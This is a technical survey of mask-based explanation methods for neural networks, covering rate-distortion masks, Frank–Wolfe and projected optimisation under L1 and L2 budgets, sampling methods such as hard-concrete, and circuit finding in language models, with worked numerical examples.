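In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues described explanation as a kind of lossy compression. Suppose Alice has a picture that a classifier labels "monkey", and she may send Bob only a few of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest with random values and runs the classifier. The best pixels to send are those that keep its output close to the original. The number of pixels is the rate, and the change in the output is the distortion:

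$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f(x)-f(x'))^2\big], \qquad x'_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\nu_i.$$

Here $\nu$ is an image drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data. The 2019 definition has an extra factor of one half, which changes the effect of a penalty weight but not the best mask under a budget.

Suppose the robin scores 0.90, and its masked version scores 0.80 with half of the random fills and 0.60 with the other half. The distortion is 0.05. The fall in the average score to 0.70 contributes 0.04, and the variation around that average contributes 0.01. A mask can therefore have high distortion because it removes important evidence or because the random fills make the score unstable.

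Averaging over many random fills at every step would be slow. Macdonald and colleagues instead treat the values in each layer as Gaussian and calculate how the layer changes their mean and variance. Their simplest version ignores correlations between values. Another starts from the 30 main patterns of correlation in the training pictures, and it brought out finer detail in a dog's face. Both versions minimise an estimate of the distortion, so the result still needs checking with real random fills.

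The 2019 method minimises $D(m)+\lambda\|m\|_1$ with every mask value between 0 and 1. Macdonald and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on one picture from each dataset, choosing 0.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.05 for STL-10 (colour photographs). The masks' sizes can't be predicted from these values alone. For a handwritten six, the result most resembled a mask with a budget of 100 out of 784 pixels, or 13 per cent. For two photographs, it most resembled a mask with a budget of 2,000 out of 150,528 colour values, or about 1 per cent.

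The version that Macdonald and colleagues presented in 2022 sets the size directly:

$$\min_m D(m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_1 \le k,\quad 0\le m_i\le 1.$$

A small example shows the difference. Take a linear score of three parts whose original values equal the average of the random fills. Replacing a part then leaves the average score unchanged and only adds variance. If full replacement adds variances of 3, 2 and 1, the distortion is

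$$D(m) = 3(1-m_1)^2 + 2(1-m_2)^2 + (1-m_3)^2.$$

The penalty gives these masks:

| Weight λ | Best mask | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.83, 0.75, 0.50) | 2.08 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.50, 0) | 1.17 |
| 2.4 | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.33, 0, 0) | 0.33 |

Someone who wants a total of 1 would have to find the weight of 2.4 by trial and error. Limiting the total to 1 gives the same mask, and the weight can then be calculated from it. At this mask, a small increase in either of the first two values lowers the distortion by 2.4 per unit, so moving strength from one to the other doesn't lower it further.

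Penalties remain common even when the task is defined with a budget. *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) defines a rate-distortion explanation as a binary mask with at most a given number of pixels, but computes it with a continuous mask and a weighted L1 penalty.

Kervadec and colleagues use a similar constraint in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. During training, they penalise the network when the sum of its soft labels for an object falls outside a given range. Like an L1 budget, this constraint controls the sum without favouring binary values.

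### Projected gradient descent

An ordinary gradient step may take the mask over its budget. Projected gradient descent corrects this after every step by moving to the nearest mask that satisfies the constraints. If the step leads to the values $z_i$, the nearest mask under an L1 budget is

$$m_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\ z_i-\theta)\big).$$

The projection subtracts the same number $\theta$ from the value of every part, so the parts with the smallest values reach 0 first. If the values, once limited to the range from 0 to 1, already sum to at most $k$, then $\theta$ is 0. Otherwise, $\theta$ is the amount that brings their sum down to $k$.

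In the three-part example, the slopes of the distortion at the empty mask are −6, −4 and −2. A gradient step with step size 0.25 gives $(1.5, 1, 0.5)$. With a budget of 1, $\theta$ is 0.75 and the projected mask is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, which reduces the distortion from 6 to 2.31. The next step gives about $(0.56, 0.44, 0)$ and a distortion of 2.21, close to the minimum of 2.20 at $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$.

The software has to find $\theta$ at every step. Macdonald and colleagues do this by sorting the values, which takes time proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ parts. This is fast enough for pictures, but projections onto more complicated sets can be much slower.

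### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, avoids projection. At each step it treats the distortion as if it were linear, finds the mask $v$ that would be best under that assumption, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$v = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\|v\|_1\le k,\ 0\le v_i\le 1}\ \sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial m_i}\,v_i, \qquad m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,m + \eta\,v.$$

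The step size $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Both $m$ and $v$ satisfy the budget, so any weighted average of them does too. This holds only if the set of allowed masks is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Macdonald and colleagues therefore limit the size and minimise the distortion, because a limit on the distortion would give a set that isn't convex.

Under an L1 budget, the mask that solves the linear problem gives a value of 1 to the $k$ parts with the most negative slopes and 0 to the rest, because each part contributes its slope times its value. If fewer than $k$ parts have a negative slope, only those get a 1. Every target $v$ is therefore a binary mask with at most $k$ parts set to 1, and the current mask is always a weighted average of the starting mask and these targets.

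In the example with a budget of 1, the first part has the steepest slope at the empty mask, so the target is $(1,0,0)$. If every step goes to the point of lowest distortion, the first one goes all the way there, and the distortion falls to 3. The slopes are now 0, −4 and −2, which makes $(0,1,0)$ the next target. The best point on the way is

$$0.6\,(1,0,0) + 0.4\,(0,1,0) = (0.6,\,0.4,\,0).$$

Here the first two slopes are both −2.4 and the third is −2, so no target offers any further gain and the search stops. Although the targets were binary, the final mask has two partial values because the best mask under this budget isn't binary.

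Macdonald and colleagues use a simpler rule for the step size, $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t+1}$, and halve it when a step wouldn't lower the distortion. Without halving, the first three step sizes are about 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. After these steps, the mask is a weighted average of the starting mask (6 per cent) and the three targets (15, 29 and 50 per cent). If the starting mask is empty, a part that was only in the first target has a value of 0.15, while a part that was only in the third has 0.50. If the run stops early, the mask values therefore partly reflect when the algorithm chose each part.

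The algorithm stops after 2,000 steps, or once the improvement predicted by the linear approximation falls below $10^{-7}$. Because the distortion isn't convex, the result may be only a local optimum. On the digits, the masks hardly changed after 50 steps, and Macdonald and colleagues say that a few steps, which take seconds, are enough for accurate explanations.

Besançon, Designolle and colleagues (2025), in *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library*, give another reason to use this method. Each target has few non-zero values, so the mask stays sparse throughout the run, which helps when a user stops early. However, $t$ steps from an empty start can introduce up to $kt$ different parts, so the count stays low only if successive targets mostly contain the same parts. With $k=50$ on a digit of 784 pixels, sixteen steps could in principle reach every pixel.

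One variant of the algorithm can also move away from an earlier target, which helps it remove parts it selected too soon. It needed the fewest steps for small budgets, but it has to store the earlier targets, which made each step slower at larger budgets.

### Masks for several sizes

A mask that is best for one size may rank the parts poorly at other sizes. Macdonald and colleagues say that a mask value often means little on its own, and that the order of the values is more informative. They propose two ways to find an order that works at many sizes.

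The multi-rate method solves the problem separately for several budgets and averages the masks, much as Fong and colleagues added up their masks for several areas. The budgets went up to 400 pixels for the digits, while the fifteen budgets for the photographs ranged from 2,000 to 50,000 colour values.

The ordering method looks for the best ranking directly. Let $p_k$ be a list of $k$ ones followed by $n-k$ zeros, and let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, which rearranges a list. Then $\Pi p_k$ is the binary mask that keeps the top $k$ parts of the ranking. The method minimises the average distortion over all sizes:

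$$\min_\Pi\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D(\Pi p_k).$$

There are far too many rankings to try them all, so Macdonald and colleagues relax this problem as well. They allow any matrix with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of rankings. If the ranking A, B, C has weight 0.6 and B, A, C has weight 0.4, the mask for $k=1$ is $(0.6,0.4,0)$ and the mask for $k=2$ is $(1,1,0)$. Each mask sums to exactly $k$, and no value can fall as $k$ grows, so the masks are nested.

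The matrix has $n^2$ entries, about 615,000 for a digit but 23 billion for a photograph of the size Macdonald and colleagues used. The linear step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm also becomes harder, because it has to assign every part to a place in the ranking, which takes time that grows with $n^3$. To save time, the algorithm uses 40 randomly chosen sizes at each step instead of all 783. Macdonald and colleagues ran this method only on the digits.

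The comparison of the methods started from a completely random picture and restored the original values in order of importance. A good ranking should make the distortion fall quickly. The comparison used 50 pictures from each dataset, with 512 random fills for each digit and 64 for each photograph. The digit classifier had an accuracy of 99 per cent, and the photograph classifier, a VGG-16 network, 93.5 per cent.

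On the digits, each single-budget mask had low distortion at its own size but did less well at others. The multi-rate map came close to the best single-budget mask at every size, and the ordering method did best overall. All the rate-distortion methods clearly beat seven established alternatives, including SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad. On the photographs, the multi-rate map had lower distortion than the 2019 penalty method at all sizes. Frank–Wolfe did better than projected gradient descent until about 40 per cent of the values had been restored, and the two were similar after that. On the digits, Frank–Wolfe was only slightly better.

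The comparison with the seven alternatives favours the rate-distortion methods, because they minimise the quantity the test measures. The comparison with the penalty method is fairer, but the methods differ in more than how they control mask size. The multi-rate map also combines masks of fifteen sizes, while the penalty method uses a single mask. Averaging penalty masks over several values of $\lambda$ might also have helped, though their sizes would have been harder to space evenly.

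In the original experiments, an average of separate solutions already came close to the best single-budget masks. These results support a weaker claim than the one Besançon and colleagues later made, that the ordering method is much better than such an average.

Although the separate solutions didn't have to be consistent, both algorithms mostly kept their earlier choices and added new parts as the budget grew. For a photograph of a monkey, they selected parts of the face and body at small budgets, then added more of the body and the tail at larger ones.

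### Ablation paths

The ablation paths of Sagemüller and Verdier also connect masks of every size. The average mask value at time $t$ is exactly $1-t$, so an L1 constraint holds at every moment. Their formulas use 1 for a removed pixel, which reverses the values. The average falls at a constant rate mainly by convention, because any sequence of masks whose values only fall can be re-timed to satisfy the constraint.

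The method maximises the average score along the path,

$$P = \int_0^1 f(\Phi(x;m_t))\,dt.$$

If the classifier's score stayed at 1 until some time $t^*$ and then dropped to 0, $P$ would equal $t^*$, the share of the picture removed before the label was lost. Maximising $P$ would then amount to finding the smallest mask that preserves the label.

Sagemüller and Verdier's description of the constraints shows a close link with the ordering method. The picture as a whole loses strength at a constant rate, and each pixel loses a total of 1 over the whole path. If the path has as many steps as the picture has pixels, the amounts lost form a matrix with non-negative entries in which each row and each column adds up to 1. The ordering method searches the set of all such matrices. The two methods optimise different things and search in different ways. Ablation paths need only a few time points, which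 makes them practical for photographs.

The search starts with a uniform fade, in which every pixel has the value $1-t$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the score at each time point and subtract its average over the pixels, so that the update leaves the total unchanged.
2. Update the masks and smooth them to discourage adversarial patterns.
3. If the user wants sharper masks, apply the saturation step.
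4. Correct any pixel whose value rises along the path, and limit all values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Re-time the path so that the average value again falls at a constant rate.

The saturation step replaces each value $m$ with

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\tanh\big(\zeta(2m-1)\big)}{\tanh\zeta}+1\right).$$

$\zeta$ sets how strongly each application pushes a value towards 0 or 1. At the usual $\zeta = 0.8$, ten applications in a row would raise a value from 0.7 to 0.97, though in practice the gradient updates between applications can push it back.

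Saturation normally conflicts with a fixed total. If most of a mask's values are above 0.5, pushing them towards 1 makes the mask too large. An ablation path includes masks of every size, so re-timing can move the enlarged mask to an earlier point on the path without changing its values. Saturation is still optional because it didn't always improve the maps in the pointing tests on VOC and COCO.

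Optimising a path can still produce adversarial masks. Sagemüller and Verdier found that a path can keep its score high by following an unusual pattern that the classifier happens to accept. One of their remedies is to optimise two paths together, one to keep the label for as long as possible and the other to lose it as early as possible, with an extra step that keeps their masks similar. This similarity makes it harder for both paths to rely on unusual patterns.

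### A new budget at every training step

A more recent method has the budget built into the formula for the mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, explain language models by masking internal components such as attention heads. A removed component takes the value it would have had on a contrasting prompt, and a partial mask value mixes the two. The method learns a score $s_i$ for each component, and the mask is

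$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i+c_k)}},$$

where the software chooses $c_k$ so that the values add up to $k$. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a budget of 2 gives about $(0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18)$ and a budget of 1 gives about $(0.53, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05)$. The order is the same for both budgets, and every value rises with $k$.

At each training step, the method draws a new $k$ at random and adjusts the scores to reduce the model's error. It therefore minimises the average error over all sizes, just as the ordering method minimises average distortion, but it needs only $n$ scores instead of a matrix with $n^2$ entries. It also needs no projection or size penalty.

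The method leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, fully replaces the others and measures the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the wrong one. If the subsets matched the full model at every size, the score would be about 1, so 5.6 means that some subsets produce a much larger margin than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no upper limit. On a second measure, which checks only whether the right answer scores higher and gives more weight to small subsets, their method either led or came close behind Integrated Gradients, a path method.

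Mask-learning methods with size penalties did worse, even with separate masks for different sizes, and needed roughly 50 times as much computation. This is stronger evidence for training across budgets than the photograph experiment is, because the penalty methods also had several sizes to choose from.

### An L2 budget

All the budgets so far limit the sum of the mask values. Experiments with an L2 budget on an explanation mask seem to be scarce, so the method below is a derivation from standard optimisation and still needs testing. For the preservation game, the problem is

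$$\max_m f(\Phi(x;m)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_2\le\sqrt{k},\quad 0\le m_i\le1.$$

For projected gradient descent, suppose a step leads to the values $z_i$. The nearest allowed mask is

$$m_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\ c\,z_i)\big),$$

where $c$ is the largest number up to 1 for which the mask fits the budget. To see why, add a multiple $\mu$ of the squared norm to the squared distance from $z$. Without the limits of 0 and 1, the minimum for each part is $z_i/(1+\mu)$, so every value shrinks by the same factor. The limits then apply to each part separately. The L1 projection subtracts a common amount and removes weak parts, while the L2 projection divides by a common factor and leaves every positive value positive.

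Without the limits of 0 and 1, rescaling would be enough. *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) notes that projecting onto a sphere in the L2 norm only requires dividing by the norm, while the L1 case has no such formula. With the limits, the software has to search for the scaling factor $c$, because clipping changes the norm. Take $z=(2,\,1,\,0.5,\,-0.3)$ and $k=2$. Setting the negative value to 0, rescaling to a norm of $\sqrt2$ and then clipping gives about $(1,0.62,0.31,0)$, whose squares add up to only 1.48. The correct factor is $c\approx0.89$, which after clipping gives about $(1,0.89,0.45,0)$, whose squares add up to the required 2.

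The Frank–Wolfe target has a similar form. If $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to mask value $i$, the best target is

$$v_i = \min\big(1,\ c\,\max(0,g_i)\big).$$

Here $c$ may be any positive number, and the software increases it until the squares add up to $k$. If only $k$ or fewer parts have positive slopes, the target keeps them all in full. When no value reaches 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the target directly:

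$$v = \sqrt{k}\,\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|_2},$$

where $g^+$ is the gradient with its negative entries set to 0.

From an empty mask under an L2 budget, the first Frank–Wolfe step is $\eta v$, so the new mask is the positive part of the gradient, scaled to a fixed length. The first step of projected gradient descent gives the same mask as a full Frank–Wolfe step if it is long enough to reach the budget. Under an L1 budget, the two algorithms can differ from the first step. In the three-part example, Frank–Wolfe's first mask was $(1,0,0)$ and projected gradient descent's was $(0.75,0.25,0)$.

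This first step is closely related to an older explanation method. If the operator fades a pixel from its original value $x_i$ to a baseline $b_i$, the chain rule gives

$$g_i = (x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

At the empty mask, this is the change in the pixel times the slope of the score on the baseline picture. Input-times-gradient uses the same product but usually takes the slope on the original picture. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, whose first gradient is this kind of product with the average subtracted. The subtraction is necessary because their mask values must always add up to $k$.

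The first step takes little computation, but the mask it produces can differ greatly from the final one. For example, the head pixel reaches its full effect at a quarter of its strength, while the lawn pixel's effect grows steadily. Their slopes at the empty mask are 1.6 and 0.10, respectively. With an L2 budget of 1, a full first step gives the head pixel almost 1 and the lawn pixel 0.06, whereas the best mask gives them 0.25 and 0.97.

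An L2 budget has two advantages. It gives graded values without a sorting loss that pushes them towards 0 or 1, so it doesn't need a weight for that loss either. Its targets also change smoothly, so two parts with nearly equal slopes get nearly equal values, whereas the L1 target may keep one and drop the other because their slopes differ slightly.

*What's Behind the Mask* (2022) contains a closely related problem with an exact solution. Its masks mark uncertain pixels in the output of models that turn one image into another. The method makes the sum of the mask values as large as possible while limiting the expected error that the mask lets through. When the error is squared, the limit becomes

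$$\sum_i e_i m_i^2\le\alpha,$$

where $e_i$ is the expected squared error at pixel $i$. This is an L2 budget with a different weight for each pixel. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the best mask values are proportional to $1/e_i$. Errors of 1, 2 and 4 with $\alpha=1$ give about $(0.76,0.38,0.19)$. The grading makes sense here because each value reflects a measured error. A classifier's score usually has no such simple formula.

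*Multimodal Clickbait Detection by De-confounding Biases Using Causal Representation Inference* (2024) also provides some evidence for continuous masks. In its detector of misleading headlines, continuous masks on the features consistently outperformed binary ones. An L2 penalty gave an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, about 1.2 to 2 per cent higher than an L0 penalty. This suggests that graded masks can preserve more useful information. However, these masks help the detector make predictions instead of explaining a trained model, and their norms are penalised instead of limited.

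The main weakness of an L2 budget is that it doesn't determine how many parts the mask keeps. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, a budget that allows 100 pixels at full strength also allows every pixel at a strength of 0.36.

The budget also doesn't determine the threshold for including a part in the explanation. For the three-part distortion example, an L2 budget of 1 gives mask values of about $(0.69, 0.59, 0.42)$. A threshold of 0.65 keeps one part, 0.5 keeps two and 0.4 keeps all three. To choose between them, the user has to run the model with each resulting binary mask.

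## Searching for binary masks by sampling or direct search

Sampling methods test binary masks during the search. They give each part of the input a probability, use these probabilities to draw a mask of zeros and ones, and run the model on the masked input. The probabilities can change gradually even though every mask is binary.

### From mask values to probabilities

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of keeping part $i$, with a separate random draw for each part. The preservation game becomes

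$$\min_\pi\ \lambda\sum_i \pi_i - \mathbb{E}_m\big[f(\Phi(x;m))\big].$$

The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of parts kept, or the expected L0 norm of the mask. Unlike the L0 norm itself, this expected value has a useful slope. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) used this idea to remove weights from a network during training, and many later explanation methods borrow its technique.

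The slope of the expected score is the average score with the part kept minus the average score with the part removed:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \pi_i} = \mathbb{E}[f\mid m_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid m_i=0].$$

For the robin's breast pixel with the brightness detector, this is $0.90-0.80=0.10$. The dip at half strength has no effect, because the model never receives a half-strength pixel.

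Estimating this slope from a few samples is harder. REINFORCE, a standard estimator, multiplies the score of each draw by a factor that depends on the outcome. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is 2 if the pixel stays and −2 if it is removed, so a single draw estimates the slope as either 1.8 or −1.6. These estimates average 0.10, but it takes many draws to detect such a small slope under so much noise. Subtracting a typical score of 0.85 from each score before multiplying would remove the noise in this one-pixel case, but much of it remains when hundreds of other pixels also switch on and off.

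### The hard-concrete trick

Louizos and colleagues accept some partial values in exchange for less noisy gradients. Their hard-concrete distribution starts with a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\ln\alpha]/\beta\big)},\qquad m=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

The search adjusts $\ln\alpha$, which controls how likely a part is to stay. The number $s$ follows the concrete (or Gumbel-Softmax) distribution, so it is never exactly 0 or 1. The second formula stretches the range of $s$ to run from $\gamma=-0.1$ to $\zeta=1.1$, then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

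Suppose $\ln\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and the draw is $u=0.3$. Then $\ln u-\ln(1-u)$ is about −0.85. Adding 1 and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.31, so $s$ is 0.58. Stretching $s$ gives a mask value of 0.59. A draw of $u=0.6$ gives 1.03 after stretching, which is clipped to 1, and $u=0.05$ gives −0.08, which is clipped to 0.

All the randomness is in $u$, so the software can calculate how each mask value changes with $\ln\alpha$. It can also calculate the expected size exactly, by adding up each part's probability of a non-zero value:

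$$P(m_i\neq0)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\ln\alpha_i+\beta\ln(-\gamma/\zeta)\big)}.$$

In the example this probability is 0.90. The mask value is exactly 0 in 10 per cent of draws, exactly 1 in 45 per cent and partial in the other 45 per cent. A clipped value doesn't move when $\ln\alpha$ changes slightly, so only the partial draws provide information from the score. The trick therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar half-strength inputs but doesn't remove it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the share of partial draws to 9 per cent, but makes their slopes steeper and the gradients noisier.

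Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a different sampling rule. If $\theta$ is the estimated probability that a part belongs in the mask, they draw a partial value with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$. This is 9 per cent of draws at $\theta=0.9$, and the share falls to zero as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. They draw the partial values evenly from 0 to 1, so the average slope equals the score at 1 minus the score at 0. For the breast pixel, the slope is −1.1 at some strengths and 1.3 at others, but it averages 0.10. The match is exact only if the same draw fully keeps or removes each of the other parts. In tests on the small language model GPT-2, this rule gave better masks than hard-concrete sampling at every mask size.

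For images, it is less clear that binary sampling helps. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a network to produce masks, then tried binary Gumbel-Softmax masks. They found no major improvement in locating objects. When both versions filled in removed regions the same way, the localisation error was 42.9 per cent for binary masks and 39.4 per cent for continuous ones. Most of their continuous masks already had values close to 0 or 1, so binary sampling had little to correct.

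### Holding the expected size at a target

Like any other penalty weight, a fixed weight on the expected size doesn't set the mask's size in advance. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let the weight adjust itself. For a target of $k$ parts, the problem is

$$\max_\lambda\ \min_\pi\ \ \lambda\Big(\sum_i\pi_i-k\Big)-\mathbb{E}[f].$$

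The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. After each step, the software raises $\lambda$ if the expected size is above the target and lowers it if below, so $\lambda$ stops changing only when the expected size equals the target. With a target of 4, an expected size of 6 and a multiplier step of 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.02.

Bastings and colleagues used this method to select words from beer reviews, with a distribution closely related to the hard-concrete. They achieved their target selection rates of 13 per cent of the words for a beer's look and 7 per cent each for its smell and taste. Between 90 and 98 per cent of the selected words lay in passages that people had marked as relevant, compared with 81 to 95 per cent for their REINFORCE version. However, they trained the classifier together with the selector, so these masks don't explain an existing classifier.

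The target is harder to hit in large networks. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) set a target for the share of connections to remove, raise it gradually from 0, and add a second multiplier on the squared distance from it. Their runs still tended to end slightly below the target, so they recommend setting it above 1. Since a network can't lose more than all of its connections, the target then becomes another setting to tune.

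*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) swaps the objective and the constraint. Its method, DiffMask, minimises the expected number of words kept and uses the multiplier to limit how much the model's output may change. Fong and colleagues have the same aim with extremal perturbations. DiffMask uses a single multiplier for the whole dataset, so it controls the average change, and the output for an individual text may change more.

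### When the probabilities do not settle

A target on the expected size can itself keep probabilities away from 0 and 1. Suppose the user asks for three robin pixels. The best three-pixel mask, which shows the head and half of the breast, scores 0.65. Now keep both head pixels every time and each breast pixel with probability 0.5. The draws contain two, three or four pixels, with three on average, and their average score is

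$$0.25\times0.60+0.5\times0.65+0.25\times0.80=0.675.$$

This beats the best mask of exactly three pixels, so longer training won't push all the probabilities to 0 or 1. Since both breast pixels have the same probability, any threshold gives a mask with two pixels or four.

If the weight is fixed and the draws are truly binary, at least one of the best solutions is a binary mask. The total changes linearly with each probability when the others stay the same, so setting that probability to the better of 0 and 1 never makes the total worse. A probability near 0.5 may therefore mean only that the part's effect is close to the weight, or that the search stopped too early.

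Researchers also compute the final mask in different ways. For the part with $\ln\alpha=1$, Louizos and colleagues' formula removes the randomness and gives a value of 0.78. Bhaskar and colleagues apply a threshold such as 0.5, which would turn 0.78 into 1. De Cao and colleagues report the probability of a non-zero value, 0.90, because any non-zero value lets some information through. Bastings and colleagues use whichever is most likely: 0, 1 or a partial value. The same trained probabilities can therefore give different explanations, and only thresholding guarantees a binary one.

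Even if the probabilities converge, they may converge to the wrong mask. De Cao and colleagues checked this on sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough to search exhaustively. With a separate search for each sentence, hard-concrete sampling found an optimal mask for 33 per cent of the sentences and REINFORCE for 9 per cent. The hard-concrete masks were close to optimal on average.

Even a perfect search can produce a misleading mask. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. The exact search kept a single 8, because one 8 is enough to give the answer "more 8s". The network must have counted both digits to get the full lists right, so the smallest sufficient mask hides most of what it did. They call this hindsight bias. To avoid it, they train a small network, on many inputs, to predict the mask from the model's early layers. A word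 can then be masked only if those layers already contain enough information to show that it is unnecessary. On the counting task, this method kept every 8 and every 1.

### Random masks and evolution

Some models return a score but no gradients, for example because they run on another company's servers. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs only the scores. It draws many random masks, runs the model on the image under each one, and gives every pixel the average score of the masks that kept it.

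Suppose RISE treats the robin's head and breast as two blocks, keeping each independently with probability 0.5, and the lawn has no effect. The score is 0.05 with neither block, 0.60 with one and 0.80 with both. The head's value is the average score over the masks that keep it, which is the average of 0.60 and 0.80, or 0.70. The breast's value is the same. The lawn gets 0.51, the average over all masks. The binary masks therefore produce a continuous map in which a value of 0.51 means no effect.

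The map treats the two redundant blocks equally, whereas a search for a two-pixel mask has to choose one. The map's contrast depends on how much the random masks keep. If they keep each block with probability 0.9, the head scores 0.78 and the lawn 0.76, because the breast is nearly always there to support the label. If each block is kept or removed independently, subtracting the overall average from the map leaves a multiple of the slope of the expected score with respect to each block's probability of being kept. RISE therefore amounts to the first step of a sampling search, without the later steps that would find which parts are enough together.

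Evolutionary methods build new masks from earlier ones. *ES-Mask*, by Sun, Song and colleagues, explains time-series models with masks made of strips, each covering one feature over several consecutive time steps. Here a 1 marks a measurement to replace, so this is a form of the deletion game. The search starts with random masks and favors those that change the prediction most. It makes new masks by moving a strip in time, swapping it for a random one or combining strips from two parents. The number and length of the strips limit the mask's size, so there is no size penalty.

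*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) places the masks on a grid and lets each one combine only with its neighbours. The paper compares methods on synthetic data with known relevant entries, measuring how many of these entries each method finds. CGS-Mask scored 0.79 to 0.82, Dynamask 0.56 to 0.63 and RISE 0.33 to 0.35. The measure averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which favours binary masks. A continuous mask that gives every relevant entry 0.35 and everything else 0 ranks the entries perfectly but scores only 0.35.

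In a test on hospital records, Lu and colleagues replaced the 10% of the input that each method marked as most important. The change in the predicted risk of death, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.084 for CGS-Mask and 0.072 for Dynamask. This comparison also favours CGS-Mask because it maximises that change directly, while Dynamask selects measurements that preserve the prediction. Using strips added little, since masks made of single points reached 0.082.

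The strips seem to make masks easier to read. In a survey of 254 people, more than 65 per cent ranked the strip masks first among six kinds. In a short test of reading importance from masks, people took about 6 seconds with a strip mask and were 85 per cent accurate, compared with 19 seconds and 41 per cent for numerical masks. These results support presenting explanations as binary masks, but they don't show that the masks match what the model uses.

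### Masks over a model's internal parts

The case for a binary choice is stronger inside a network. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of components that performs a task without the rest. A component at 0.4 strength isn't clearly in or out of the circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, puts a hard-concrete mask on the connections, or edges, between the components of a language model. A removed edge carries the value it would have on a slightly altered prompt, such as one with different names. In one task, GPT-2 has to name the person who receives an object. After Edge Pruning removed 96.6 per cent of the edges, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's predictions was 0.25, compared with 0.92 for a greedy search that tests edges one at a time and 3.47 for a fast gradient approximation. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, the greedy search more than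 five hours and the gradient approximation 21 seconds. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs.

In CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating logical expressions. The circuit answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. But it gave the same answer as the full model only 90 per cent of the time, so the two sometimes behave differently despite their similar accuracy. A second circuit, for prompts that include worked examples, had 1,464 edges and shared 653 with the first. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes how to save time by using the fast approximation to discard low-scoring edges before Edge Pruning begins. The cutoff has to be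 lenient, because some edges score low individually but matter in combination.

The choice of replacement value affects these results as much as the search does. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information about the input, or it can add misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

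$$a^*=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement causes the average damage of the constants it draws, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

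If a component's value is 1 or −1 equally often and the next layer squares it, the result is always 1, so the model gets no information about the input from the component. Replacing the component with its mean, 0, changes the result to 0 and makes the component look important, while replacing it with the optimal constant, 1, changes nothing. For a typical component of GPT-2 on the naming task, replacing it with the optimal constant did a third as much damage as using the mean and a ninth as much as using zero.

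The best circuits with 1,000 edges also had 32 per cent less error with optimal constants than with values from altered prompts, and 62 per cent less than with means. But the search adjusts the constants along with the mask, so the constants can supply information that is the same in every example, such as the fact that the answer is a name. A circuit that works with these constants may need that information to do the task.

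A mask can also select features instead of edges. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a search over features that sparse autoencoders found at four depths of the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activity as a short list of active features. The search uses continuous sparsification, which needs no random draws. Each feature has a score $s$ and a mask value $1/(1+e^{-\beta s})$, and $\beta$ increases during the run. A score of 0.2 gives 0.55 at $\beta=1$, 0.88 at $\beta=10$ and almost exactly 1 at $\beta=50$, while a score of −0.2 ends near 0. The masks are therefore mostly partial at first and nearly binary by the end.

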